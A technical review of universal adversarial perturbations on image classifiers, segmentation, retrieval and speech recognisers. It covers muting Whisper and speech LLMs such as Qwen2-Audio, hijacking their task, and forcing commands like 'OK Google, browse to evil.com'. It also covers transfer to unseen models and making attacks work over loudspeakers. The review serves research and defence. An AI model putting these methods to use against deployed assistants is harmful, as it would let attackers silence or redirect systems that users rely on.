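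| all four | 95.1% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |

No segment muted more than two models. Raina and colleagues explain that the end-of-text token, unlike a word, has no real sound that all models must learn, so each model may place it somewhere different among its internal vectors. They compared the token's position relative to ordinary words across pairs of models, and treated a large difference as a sign that no shared sound exists.

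The joint results fit this explanation poorly. By that measure, tiny differs too much from both base and medium to share a segment with either, yet the table shows a shared segment for each pair. The first row also doesn't show that tiny and base have no common solution, because training on a third model found one. The search seems to have failed in that row, and a better search might mute more than two models.

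### Quieter segments

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found that a quieter, shorter segment can mute the two English-only models they tested, tiny and small. Muting stayed effective with the amplitude limit lowered to about 0.005 and, at that limit, the segment shortened to about 0.4 seconds.

They also tried a looser goal that rewards the end-of-text token anywhere among the first few tokens. At the 0.005 limit, this raised the share of muted recordings from 80.4% to 97.9% on the tiny model but lowered it from 94.8% to 22.5% on the small model, where training did not converge. Most of their results come from single runs on a small part of the data, so the thresholds are approximate.

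### Making Whisper translate

Muting replaces every transcript with the same empty text. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) tried for an output that still depends on the speech. They prepended a segment that makes the multilingual medium model translate into English while its task token says "transcribe". For each training recording xⱼ, they first had Whisper translate it normally to get a text yⱼ, then maximised

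Σⱼ log P( yⱼ | a ⊕ xⱼ, task = transcribe )

The attack was tested on French speech at three strengths. The weak version has the same limits as the muting segment. The medium version allows ten times the weak version's amplitude, and the strong version allows 100 times and lasts 5.12 seconds. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, as is usual for Whisper, the strong version's limit of 2.0 doesn't constrain the amplitude.

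In the table, "English" is the average probability, according to a language detector, that the output is in English. BLEU measures the overlap in word sequences between the output and a reference translation, and WER also compares the two. COMET is a learned score of translation quality.

| Setting and attack | English | BLEU | COMET | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe, no attack | 0% | 0.4 | 14.9 | 115% |
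| Transcribe, weak | 42.9% | 8.6 | 16.5 | 91.5% |
| Transcribe, medium | 62.4% | 11.0 | 32.9 | 79.4% |
| Transcribe, strong | 98.2% | 17.5 | 47.4 | 57.6% |
| Translate, no attack | 100% | 17.4 | 51.0 | 55.3% |

With the strong attack, Whisper's output comes close to its normal translations. The weak one leaves the output in French for more than half of the recordings, although a muting segment with the same limits silenced this model on almost all English recordings. Changing the task therefore seems harder than stopping the output, perhaps because the attacker has to influence a whole sentence instead of one token.

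For nearly every recording, the segment either switches the output completely to English or leaves it in French, so the average of 42.9% does not come from outputs that mix the two languages. A stronger attack switches more recordings. The first few words may determine the language of the rest, since the decoder bases each new token on the earlier ones.

The strong attack also produced English for German, Russian and Korean speech, with average probabilities above 95%, but the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones. BLEU fell from 18.9 to 13.0 for German and from 14.6 to 10.4 for Russian, partly because Whisper invented text. With Russian speech, 167 outputs began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one without the attack. The decoder seems to have treated the segment itself as speech.

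### Speech language models

Some newer systems connect a speech encoder to a large language model that follows written instructions about the recording. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked two of them, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, which both have several times as many parameters as Whisper medium. The table shows the share of LibriSpeech recordings muted by segments of different lengths.

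| Segment length | Qwen2-Audio, greedy decoding | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy decoding | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

A segment of the length that muted Whisper does not mute these models, though it still raised Qwen2-Audio's WER from 6.6% to 22.1% with greedy decoding. Ma and colleagues attribute the need for longer segments to the models' size. Granite-Speech resists the attack better under beam search because its default settings favour longer outputs, while the attack is meant to produce an empty one.

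Their tests also show that, at least on Qwen2-Audio, a new language can weaken the attack more than a new task. A 3.2-second segment trained on English transcription still muted 99.7% of English recordings when the model was instructed to translate them into French. It muted only 74.0% of German recordings when the task was still transcription.

Another segment had the opposite effect to the attack on Whisper, making Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech when told to translate it into French. The transcripts had a WER of 6.3%, close to the model's 5.2% when told to transcribe. The segment worked equally well when the model was told to translate into Chinese, an instruction not used in training the segment.

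Ma and colleagues also trained segments to mute only some speakers. One muted 92.2% of recordings by women but also 14.7% of those by men. Another muted 92.6% of Chinese recordings and no English ones, though the English WER rose from 5.6% to 14.9%. The fixed sound's effect depends on features of the voice or language that the model already detects.

### Longer phrases on newer recognisers

Forcing a chosen sentence has become more practical since 2021. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) tested prepended sounds on 13 recognisers, five of them CTC models. The other eight were six versions of Whisper and two recognisers with a language model as decoder. On these eight, the sounds forced the exact text "OK Google, browse to evil.com" for 83.9% to 99.6% of recordings. The sounds lasted 1.75 to 3 seconds, with a limit of 0.05, so they were shorter and quieter than those Lu and colleagues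 used for six words, and they succeeded more often. The two studies attacked different models, however, so the improvement may come from Whisper's decoder as much as from the attack.

The results for this exact-text attack include no CTC models. Only a less demanding test covers all 13 recognisers. In that test, the transcript must begin with "Give me a wrong answer" and continue with what the speaker said. Sounds of 1 to 1.5 seconds produced this opening on 92.1% to 100% of recordings. The CTC models were no harder to attack here, at 94.2% to 99.9%, and they transcribed the rest more accurately, with an average WER of 3% compared with 15% for Whisper. Consistent with the 2021 findings, a sound before the speech can insert words into a CTC transcript but has little effect on the output for later frames.

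For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues found that raising the cross-entropy of the normal transcript worked poorly on large models. They instead maximised the squared difference between the encoder's vectors with and without the adversarial sound. On the full-size Whisper large-v3, this increased the WER from 16% to 103%, while on the base model both losses gave about 100%. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, so many of these outputs may have been empty.

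### What would a listener notice?

Speech partly masks noise added over it, but the noise lowers the quality of the whole recording. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) argues that such noise has to be fairly strong to work on all inputs, and that this makes it excessive. A prepended sound leaves the speech clean and ends before anyone starts talking, but nothing masks it.

The 2021 experiments tested added noise and a prepended sound on the same attention-based model with the same targets, so their loudness can be roughly compared. For both an empty text and "thank you", the added noise peaked about 14 times as high as the prepended sound. Lu and colleagues weren't trying to keep either sound quiet, so the ratio between the smallest workable levels may be different. The 0.02 amplitude limit for muting Whisper is about 655 in 16-bit units, roughly twice the limit of 300 that broke most DeepSpeech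 transcripts, but the Whisper segment lasts well under a second. Raina and colleagues expect it to sound like static, since its energy is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies.

Few studies ask people how the perturbed audio sounds. *DUAP* (2026), which trains added noise on the small version of Whisper, measures the energy of the speech relative to the noise and uses another neural network to estimate how listeners would rate the result. Liu and colleagues held a listening test with 20 participants, but it didn't include added noise for comparison. They shaped their prepended sounds to resemble a phone notification or a car horn and strengthened them for playback through loudspeakers. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated these sounds 2.4 to 2.9 for naturalness, while real environmental sounds averaged 4.1. For unusualness, the prepended sounds scored 2.8 to 3.4, compared with 1.7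 for the real ones.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the sounds could plausibly blend into everyday surroundings. The participants noticed a difference, but they listened with headphones in a quiet place and rated each clip for oddness, which people in a meeting wouldn't do. The test also shows that energy alone is an incomplete measure of audibility. The sounds made for Whisper's turbo model stayed closest to the original notification or horn by that measure, but were rated the least natural.

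## Why does one perturbation work on so many different inputs?

Universal perturbations work on image classifiers, segmentation models, image retrieval systems and speech recognisers, even though the inputs have little in common. The two main explanations are geometric and feature-based. The geometric explanation is that the decision boundaries near different inputs have similar orientations, so the same perturbation can move many inputs across them. The feature explanation is that the network recognises the perturbation as a pattern and responds to it more strongly than to the image. Most of the direct evidence for both comes from image classifiers.

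### Boundaries that face the same way

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first estimated how long a universal perturbation would have to be if the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations. In a space of d dimensions, a random perturbation has only about 1/√d of its length along any given line, so it needs a length of about √d · r to cross a boundary at distance r. For most ImageNet photographs this is about 20,000, while the photographs themselves have an average length of about 50,000. If the boundaries were unrelated, even the best universal perturbation would need a length of about 20,000, but one with a length of only 2,000 changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels.

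"Universal adversarial perturbations" tested whether the decision boundaries near different images face similar directions. It computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary it reaches, so it shows which way the boundary faces. The paper scaled the perturbations to length 1, collected them in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the perturbations as a group extend along each of a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the strongest. In a linear classifier with two classes, all the perturbations lie along one line, so only one singular value is above zero. The values fell quickly for CaffeNet, whereas they decline slowly for random vectors, so a small number of directions accounts for most of the CaffeNet perturbations.

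They then took a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the 100 strongest directions and added it to new images. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole space.

A rough calculation suggests why 100 shared directions are enough. A vector of length 2,000 from a 100-dimensional space typically extends 2,000/√100 = 200 along any one line in that space. The estimate of 20,000 implies that the nearest boundary is about 50 away. Allowing for vectors that point away from the boundary, about 40% should cross it. The match with 38% may be partly luck, because the calculation treats the boundaries as flat and assumes that every arrow lies inside the space. The calculation also predicts that a fully random vector would have almost no effect, but such a vector changed 10% of the labels.

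*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) provides further evidence for this alignment, using a different attack. The singular values of its matrix of per-input gradient-sign perturbations also fell quickly, and its universal perturbation pointed largely along the directions with the largest singular values.

Flat boundaries don't fully explain this, because a fixed push that can carry an image over a boundary on one side moves it away from a boundary on the other. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), from largely the same group, adds curvature to the explanation. If the boundary bends around an image like the wall of a round room, a sideways move, parallel to the nearest part of the wall, reaches the wall in either direction. For an image 50 units from a wall with a radius of 5,000 units, that takes a move of about 705 units.

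The paper proves that classifiers are vulnerable if the boundaries near different images curve this way along a shared set of directions, and its experiments on deep networks support that assumption. The paper also explains why the 2017 algorithm can find many different perturbations, since most directions in the shared set would work.

The geometry doesn't explain why training produces boundaries like this. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) summarises one answer, from Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018). They link a network's vulnerability to its accuracy, arguing that the shared directions that fool it are also features it needs to tell classes apart.

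### Does the perturbation outweigh the image?

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) measured how much the image and the perturbation each contribute to a classifier's output. They ran VGG-19 on the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, getting 1,000 raw class scores each time. They then computed the correlation between the scores for the sum and the scores for each part, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

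They checked the method by adding together 1,000 random pairs of photographs. In 445 pairs, the sum got the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of these cases, that was the photograph with the higher correlation.

When a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" was added to an image, the network's scores for the result had almost no correlation with its scores for the clean image. They correlated more strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone. When Gaussian noise was added instead, the correlation with the clean image's scores was still 0.91, even with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perturbations computed for a single image also changed the label, but the scores still correlated more with those for the clean image than with those for the perturbation, which had little meaning as an input by itself.

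Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features and that images behave like noise relative to the perturbations. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the main analysis uses one randomly chosen photograph, with further examples in a supplement, and the perturbation dominated less clearly when the attack was untargeted.

The 2017 results also suggest that the image still affects the predicted label in untargeted attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the label that GoogLeNet gave to most perturbed images of each class. The classes fell into separate groups, and most groups had their own dominant label. If the perturbation alone decided the output, every image would get the same label.

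Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the training images matter. They computed targeted perturbations on photographs from other collections, which need not show any of the classifier's classes. These perturbations made GoogLeNet assign the chosen label to 59% to 60% of ImageNet test images, about the same as the 60% reached with ImageNet training images. Plain white images and Gaussian noise worked less well, so the training images can't be arbitrary. The geometric explanation could also account for these results if decision boundaries align near photographs in general.

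### A strong feature, but a crude one

Targeted universal perturbations often look like their target. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found shapes resembling birds, cats' heads and cars in perturbations for a ResNet-18 they had trained on ten broad classes. They cut 64 random patches from a perturbation and tested each separately. The patches that looked most like the target to a person also produced the target label most often.

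Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways or up and down. A per-input perturbation shifted by more than eight pixels produced the target label only 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. This fits the feature explanation, since a feature such as a bird's head is still recognizable after moving a few pixels. It may also explain how two perturbations can look alike yet be nearly perpendicular, as in the 2017 work, because shifting a fine pattern can bring its inner product with the original close to zero.

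However, the feature doesn't seem to predict the class very well. Park and colleagues gave each training photograph a random target class, added a perturbation for that class and changed the label to match. A photograph of a dog might carry a "bird" perturbation and the label "bird". A new network trained on these photographs could learn the classes only from the perturbations. On clean photographs, it reached 74.5% accuracy when the training perturbations were per-input, but only 23.2% when they were universal.

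The useful information disappeared before recognisable shapes emerged. Accuracy fell to 34.3% when each perturbation had to work on 16 images, but the shapes became clear only at about 64 images or more. A universal perturbation therefore seems to exploit a few patterns that trigger a strong response on almost any background, and to leave out many weaker cues that help a network recognise real birds.

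### Where the explanations meet

In a linear model, the two explanations are the same. If W holds the weights for all the classes, the scores for a perturbed image are

W(x + δ) + b = Wx + Wδ + b

In a linear classifier with scores Wx, the boundary between any two classes has the same orientation everywhere, and a perturbation δ adds the same Wδ to every image's scores. Wδ affects the perturbed scores more than Wx does when it varies more between classes. If its standard deviation across classes is twice that of Wx and the two are uncorrelated, the perturbed scores have a correlation of 0.89 with Wδ and 0.45 with Wx.

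Because deep networks aren't linear, a perturbation might push many images across nearby decision boundaries yet produce no recognisable output when it is the only input. This would be consistent with the geometric explanation but not the feature explanation.

*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) looks for the small input change that most alters the feature maps in one layer of the network, without using decision boundaries. According to a 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues, a perturbation computed this way from only 64 images fools classifiers on more than 60% of ImageNet validation images. Different photographs evidently share directions to which the network's internal features are sensitive, which would support either explanation.

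### Half a million labels at once

Metzen and colleagues expected segmentation to leave less room for universal perturbations because neighbouring pixels have largely overlapping receptive fields (the areas of the image that affect each pixel's label).

The static attack has only 1.57 million adjustable values, but it is meant to set 524,288 labels in each of 2,975 training images, or about 1.56 billion labels. Many labels already match the target, but the rest still far outnumber the adjustable values. One pattern can succeed only if the changes needed for different pixels and images are largely compatible.

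One perturbation may work on many inputs because the noise itself resembles the target scene. With a budget of 20, Metzen and colleagues could recognise the scene in the noise, which had mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target had buildings and fences. When they gave FCN-8s the noise alone, its predicted label map strongly resembled the target. They show this only as a picture, without a score, so it is unclear how close the match was.

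If the noise is a faint picture of the target, overlapping receptive fields can help the attacker. A patch of building-like texture affects the predictions for many neighbouring pixels, and the target usually assigns most of those pixels the same label. This fits the feature explanation well. Aligned boundaries could also make the attack succeed, but alignment alone gives no reason to expect the noise to look like the target.

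Metzen and colleagues suggest that networks learn to tolerate changes in contrast, which is normally desirable but can let a low-contrast perturbation outweigh the real street scene it is added to. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues point instead to networks' sensitivity to high frequencies, meaning fine detail.

The attack that hides pedestrians is harder to explain by dominance, because most of the background keeps its labels, so the noise can't be replacing the whole scene with another. It must interact with the image, perhaps by lowering the network's response to people more than its response to roads and buildings. A perturbation could do this if its direction crossed the decision boundaries around "person" but ran roughly parallel to the others.

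### Search results and transcripts

In retrieval, the relevant boundary separates queries closer to picture a from queries closer to picture b. For embeddings of length 1, a query q is closer to a when q · (a − b) is positive, so the boundary has the same orientation in embedding space for every query. Whether one pixel change works on many queries therefore depends on how similarly the network turns pixel changes into embedding changes for different photographs. The singular-value test could measure this, but *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* doesn't include it.

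Li and colleagues show that their perturbations look alike when the extractors share a backbone, the convolutional network beneath the pooling step, and very different when they don't. The choice between MAC and GeM pooling makes little difference. This suggests that the attack exploits what the backbone has learned to detect, but the boundary explanation predicts the same result, since the backbone also determines the boundaries.

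The search results are more informative. If the noise contains a feature of its own, it should move different queries towards the same part of the embedding space. The paper's examples suggest that it does, because dogs, sculptures and oil paintings replaced landmarks in the results. However, the pair-wise and list-wise losses are designed to pull queries towards distant clusters, which may already contain sculptures and paintings. The dogs are better evidence because they appeared with label-wise noise, and that loss only pushes a query out of its own cluster. But the paper gives only a few examples and doesn't measure how often this happens.

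In speech recognition, Neekhara and colleagues found that their perturbation worked better than random noise, and they took this as support for the geometric explanation. The result does show that the direction of the change matters, but a signal containing speech-like features would also work better than random noise, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

Targeted attacks on speech fit the feature explanation better. The perturbations made by Lu and colleagues resemble the target words, and the segment that mutes Whisper acts like the sound of the end-of-text token. But the Whisper segment plays before the speech and doesn't have to outweigh a voice at the same moment, so it is weaker evidence about noise added over a whole recording.

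### What would separate the explanations?

Both explanations predict that a universal perturbation beats random noise, works on unseen inputs and needs few training images. The feature explanation also predicts that the perturbation produces a meaningful output by itself. The geometric explanation predicts shared boundary directions even when the perturbation alone produces no meaningful output. The table shows which tests researchers have run. A dash means that the original attack paper for that setting (Metzen et al., Li et al. or Neekhara et al.) reports no such test.

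| Test | Classification | Segmentation | Retrieval | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values of boundary directions | fall quickly on CaffeNet | – | – | – |
| Output for the perturbation alone | dominates the scores in targeted attacks | resembles the target, shown as a picture | – | – |
| Effect of shifting the perturbation | universal ones keep some effect | – | – | – |

More recent work doesn't settle the question. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats the geometric explanation that decision boundaries share properties an attacker can exploit. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) describes universal perturbations as evidence of systemic vulnerabilities in a model, which fits either explanation.

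The missing tests on retrieval and speech would be easy to run. For retrieval, a researcher could compute the embedding of the noise alone and check whether perturbed queries cluster around it. For speech, they could play the DeepSpeech noise without any speech and compare the transcript with the extra text in failed transcriptions. A close match in either case would favour the feature explanation. If the noise alone produced nothing similar, the geometric explanation would look stronger for that setting.

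## Do these perturbations work on unseen models and outside digital files?

In most of the tests so far, the attacker knew the model's parameters and could set every pixel value or audio sample exactly. A real attacker may have to compute the perturbation on a different model, or play it through a loudspeaker without knowing when the victim will speak.

### Segmentation noise on other models

Metzen and colleagues computed noise that makes the segmentation network FCN-8s output one fixed street scene, then added the same noise to images for another segmentation network, PSPNet. PSPNet's IoU with the true label maps fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its IoU with the attacker's chosen scene was only 9.5%. The noise therefore made PSPNet's output mostly wrong but didn't make it match the chosen scene.

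The 9.5% may not reflect any control, because street scenes have much in common and even PSPNet's normal predictions would partly overlap with the target. The paper doesn't report how much they overlap. It also tests only one pattern on one other network, without random noise for comparison. In tests by Mopuri and colleagues, though, random noise with a budget of 10 lowered the scores of four other segmentation networks by at most 1.5 points, so such noise is unlikely to explain a loss of 67 points.

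The loss of control matters most for the attack that hides pedestrians, because it has to leave the rest of the label map unchanged. However, Metzen and colleagues report the PSPNet test only for the fixed scene.

Changing the photographs weakened the attack much less than changing the network did. Metzen and colleagues tested the Cityscapes noise without adjustment on CamVid, another collection of street scenes.

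| Measure | Cityscapes, unseen images | CamVid |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels matching the fixed scene | 91.0% | 78% |
| Pedestrian pixels hidden | 92% | 84.5% |
| Background preserved | 86% | 79.6% |

The attack still hides most pedestrians on CamVid, but it changes about 20% of the background instead of 14%, which makes it more conspicuous.

The 2026 attack on SAM3 also works on SAM3.1. Wang and colleagues reused their noise without recomputing it for the newer model, and average mask AP fell from 45.75 to 13.66. This 70% drop is about the same as the 68% drop on SAM3. The second measure, cgF1, fell from 51.72 to 20.24. Wang and colleagues call this black-box transfer because they used no gradients from SAM3.1. But it is an easy test, because SAM3.1 has the same text interface as SAM3 and the same kind of presence score.

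The noise transfers less well from images to video. Wang and colleagues computed it on still images, added it to the start of 15-frame clips, and scored only the later, clean frames. Perturbing the first frame lowered mask AP on the other 14 from 47.45 to 43.45, a loss of 8%. Perturbing the first seven lowered it from 48.26 to 42.95 on the remaining eight, a loss of 11%. These scores measure only the damage that spreads through the model's memory. The damage to the perturbed frames, which weren't scored, may be much greater.

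### Retrieval noise and the backbone

*Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* tests each list-wise perturbation on all six feature extractors. The table gives mean dropping rates, averaged over the two pooling methods. The last three columns show results on a different backbone.

| Noise computed on | Same extractor | Same backbone, other pooling | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
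| AlexNet | 52.6% | 36.6% | – | 12.7% | 9.9% |
| VGG-16 | 65.8% | 63.2% | 15.5% | – | 19.0% |
| ResNet101 | 65.5% | 63.1% | 15.1% | 22.4% | – |

On VGG-16 and ResNet101, an attacker hardly needs to know which pooling method the system uses. Noise computed on ResNet101 with GeM did more damage to ResNet101 with MAC (67.9%) than noise computed on ResNet101 with MAC itself (62.6%). Pooling only condenses the feature maps that the backbone produces, so noise that corrupts the maps does harm whichever pooling method follows. AlexNet is a partial exception, since noise computed on it lost about a third of its effect when the pooling changed.

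When perturbations transfer between backbones, individual dropping rates range from 7.6% to 23.9% and average 16%, only about a quarter of the white-box effect. This is probably still more than arbitrary noise would achieve, because noise computed on networks with random parameters removed less than 6% of the score. All six extractors started from ImageNet weights and trained on the same landmark photographs, so shared training data isn't enough to make a perturbation transfer well.

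### Copying a search engine from its rankings

An attacker who can't see an image retrieval system's parameters can still send it queries and record the rankings it returns. Li and colleagues train a copy of the system on these rankings, a method they call rank distillation. They then use the copy's gradients to compute the perturbation, which they use against the real system.

A full ranking contains too many pairs to train on, so the method has two stages. In the first, it divides the ranking into bins, draws one picture from each, and trains the copy to put these pictures in the same order. This teaches the copy the rough layout of the whole list. In the second stage, it repeats the training on the top of the list with a smaller margin and smaller steps. For a query q, the loss is

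Σ λₘ · max( 0, d(q, rₘ) − d(q, rₙ) + β )

summed over every pair in which the real system ranks picture rₘ above picture rₙ. Here d is the distance between the copy's embeddings, β is the margin, and λₘ gives more weight to pictures near the top. Suppose β is 0.1 and the copy places rₘ at a distance of 0.7 and rₙ at 0.5. The loss for that pair is 0.3 times its weight, and it reaches zero once rₘ is closer than rₙ by at least 0.1. (The published formula has the two ranks the other way round, which would train the copy to reverse the list.)

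The next table compares the damage from noise computed on four different networks, all with the same architecture as the target.

| Target | Random parameters | Trained on ImageNet only | Distilled copy | The target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, GeM | 5.53% | 32.98% | 39.72% | 56.88% |
| VGG-16, GeM | 1.66% | 28.85% | 44.68% | 63.72% |

Perturbations made on the distilled copies do about 70% as much damage as white-box ones, far more than ordinary transfer between backbones achieves. But the attacker has to know the target's architecture. Li and colleagues assume the attacker does, because copying a system into a different architecture may not work.

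Much of the benefit comes from that knowledge alone. Using a standard ImageNet network of the right design already removes 29% to 33% of the score without querying the target. The rankings add about 7 percentage points on AlexNet and 16 on VGG-16. The ImageNet result also depends on these targets having started from ImageNet weights. A company that trained its search engine from scratch would presumably be harder to attack this way.

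### What does the Google Images test show?

Li and colleagues also tested their noise on Google Images, using 100 photographs from the Oxford and Paris collections. When they searched with the perturbed photographs, 62.85% of the results for the clean versions were missing. They used this measure because they had no list of correct answers, which they needed to compute mAP.

This is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues don't report how much the results change when the query is altered with random noise of the same strength or slightly resized. Google's collection contains a huge number of similar photographs of famous landmarks, so any small change to the query might reshuffle the results. If random noise replaced half of them, the structure of the perturbation would account for only about 13 percentage points of the change, but if noise replaced 5%, the structure would account for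 nearly all of it.

A missing result also isn't necessarily a failure, because another photograph of the same building may have replaced it. The published examples do show unrelated pictures. In one, Google's suggested keyword changed from "monochrome" to "tree", although "monochrome" was already a poor description. The noise probably has some effect on Google Images, but the 62.85% figure doesn't measure how large that effect is.

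### Transfer between models that match images and text

The evidence is broader for models that match images with captions. Fang and colleagues computed C-PGC perturbations on each of six models and tested them on the other five, which gives 30 pairs. The table shows average success rates for these pairs on Flickr30K and includes the image-only attack ETU.

| Search | Attack | Model used to compute it | Other models |
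|---|---|---|---|
| Caption for an image | C-PGC | 89.3% | 35.8% |
| Caption for an image | ETU | 82.8% | 21.1% |
| Image for a caption | C-PGC | 90.2% | 53.4% |
| Image for a caption | ETU | 87.3% | 32.6% |

C-PGC leads ETU by much more on unseen models than on the model used to compute the perturbation. Fang and colleagues attribute this to their contrastive loss, and removing it lowered the success rate of perturbations computed on ALBEF and tested on TCL from 62.1% to 35.0%. However, C-PGC also replaces a word in each caption, and they note that the number of replaced words matters especially in black-box attacks. A wrong word can spoil a search on any model, so part of the advantage may come from the replaced word rather than the image noise.

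These success rates consider only the top result. If an attack has to push every correct item out of the top ten, the C-PGC perturbation computed on ALBEF still succeeds on 80.5% of caption searches on ALBEF itself. On the other five models, its average success rate falls from 45% to 17% for captions and from 60% to 29% for images. In most of the successful black-box attacks, therefore, a user who looks through ten results would still find a correct one.

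As in segmentation, changing the dataset lowers the success rate less than changing the model does, by about 5 percentage points compared with more than 50. When the model stayed the same, perturbations trained on MSCOCO, another collection of captioned photographs, succeeded on an average of 84.5% of caption searches on Flickr30K. Those trained on Flickr30K itself reached 89.3%.

### From DeepSpeech to WaveNet

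Neekhara and colleagues tested the noise they had made for DeepSpeech on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a convolutional network for audio. As before, an attack counts as successful if the character error rate (CER) exceeds 0.5.

| Budget ε | Relative loudness | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet | Mean CER on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.49% | 26.97% | 0.37 |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80.47% | 31.18% | 0.40 |
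| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.06% | 42.05% | 0.47 |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88.24% | 63.28% | 0.60 |

The attack keeps 72% of its success rate at the loudest setting but only 37% at the quietest. Neekhara and colleagues take the 63.28% result as a sign that the attack is practical.

The results at different loudness levels give some reason for caution. When the loudness budget rises from 300 to 400, success on DeepSpeech does not increase, but success on WaveNet jumps by 21 percentage points. The features the two models share may need a stronger signal on WaveNet, or WaveNet may perform badly under loud noise of any kind. A comparison with random noise would help settle this, but Neekhara and colleagues made one only on DeepSpeech.

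Across these tests, transfer mostly depends on how much the two models have in common. The noise keeps most or all of its effect when the models are as similar as SAM3 and SAM3.1, or when two retrieval systems share a backbone and differ only in pooling. Most of the effect disappears between retrieval systems with different backbones, which have much less in common. PSPNet doesn't fit this pattern well, because noise computed on a different network destroyed its output almost completely. Differences in noise strength might explain some of the contrast, but Li and colleagues don't state the budget of their retrieval noise.

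### Getting the timing right

Someone who uploads a photograph to a search engine can change the file first, so the digital results apply, except for the effects of any resizing or compression by the website. An attacker who wants to disturb a live conversation has to get the noise to the microphone at the same time as the speech, because they can't edit the recording.

The noise for DeepSpeech starts at the first sample of each recording, but a person playing it in a room doesn't know when the victim will begin to talk. Liu and colleagues point out that most attacks with added noise assume exact alignment with the speech, which doesn't hold for live audio. They avoid the problem by playing a sound before the speech. The attacker still has to finish before the victim starts talking, because a sound that overlaps with the first words becomes added noise.

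Another solution is to make the uncertainty part of the training. *PhantomSound* (2023) accounts for the attacker's reaction time by averaging the loss over N different delays:

L_average = (1/N) · (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N)

Here Lᵢ is the loss when the sound arrives with the i-th delay. The resulting sound should work reasonably well at all of these delays instead of perfectly at one. *PhantomSound* attacks a black-box system and estimates gradients from queries, so averaging over ten delays would take ten times as many queries. A white-box attacker would only need more computing time. The sounds in *PhantomSound* last 50 to 300 milliseconds so they can fit within a single word, which typically takes 281 to 387 milliseconds.

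*AudioFool* (2023) removes the need to align the noise with the speech. It looks for a signal whose power spectral density, the distribution of its power over frequencies, stays constant over time. Recognisers generally work with the frequencies in short frames, so each frame receives roughly the same disturbance whenever the noise starts. An attacker could play such a signal continuously and wait for someone to speak. The attacker probably has less control over the transcription, though, because a chosen phrase needs different sounds in a fixed order, which a signal that stays the same over time can't easily provide.

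### Generating noise in real time

Per-input attacks are too slow for live speech, and they need the whole recording before they can start. *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2020) addresses these two problems separately.

To produce perturbations faster, they trained a generator network that turns a recording into a perturbation in one pass. The generator is a Wave-U-Net, originally built to separate sound sources, and it accepts recordings of any length. They also trained a set of numbers for each target class. Inserting the chosen class's set into the middle of the generator lets one generator target any class. The training loss combines the error for the target class with a penalty on the size of the noise. The limit on the noise starts high and shrinks during training, which they found helped the generator learn. The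 generator was up to 214 times as fast as an existing per-input attack, with a similar success rate.

The generator still doesn't work on live speech because it needs the complete recording. Xie and colleagues therefore built a universal version that produces the perturbation from a single trainable signal. They adjusted this signal until the generator's output worked across the training recordings. The attacker can save the resulting perturbation and play it without further computation. Xie and colleagues report that the fooling rate was 37.22% higher than an earlier universal attack's in white-box tests and 29.98% higher in black-box tests.

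These tests covered spoken commands, speaker recognition and environmental sounds. All three tasks give each clip a single label, so the results don't show that the generator could make a recogniser mistranscribe a sentence.

### Echo, distance and loudspeakers

Between a loudspeaker and a microphone, a sound reflects off walls and furniture, and delayed copies of it overlap. A room impulse response h records this effect. It is what the microphone would pick up if the loudspeaker played a single very short click. For any other sound δ, the microphone receives

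δ_heard(t) = h(0) · δ(t) + h(1) · δ(t − 1) + h(2) · δ(t − 2) + …

where t counts audio samples. An attacker can apply many such responses during training, so that the noise works after the echo and not just before it. This requires no real room, and it is also the basis of many tests described as over-the-air.

*Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) used such a simulation. The attack's noise makes a voice identification system mistake anyone for a chosen speaker. Without room effects, the attack succeeded 99.95% of the time at a noise level of −18.84 dB. For training, it used echoes from 100 random positions of the loudspeaker and microphone in a simulated room of 5 by 5 by 3 metres. On 20 other positions in the same room, it succeeded 90.19% of the time at the same noise level. This result doesn't show how well the noise would work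 in a room with other dimensions or furniture. The simulation also may not capture the distortion that a cheap loudspeaker adds.

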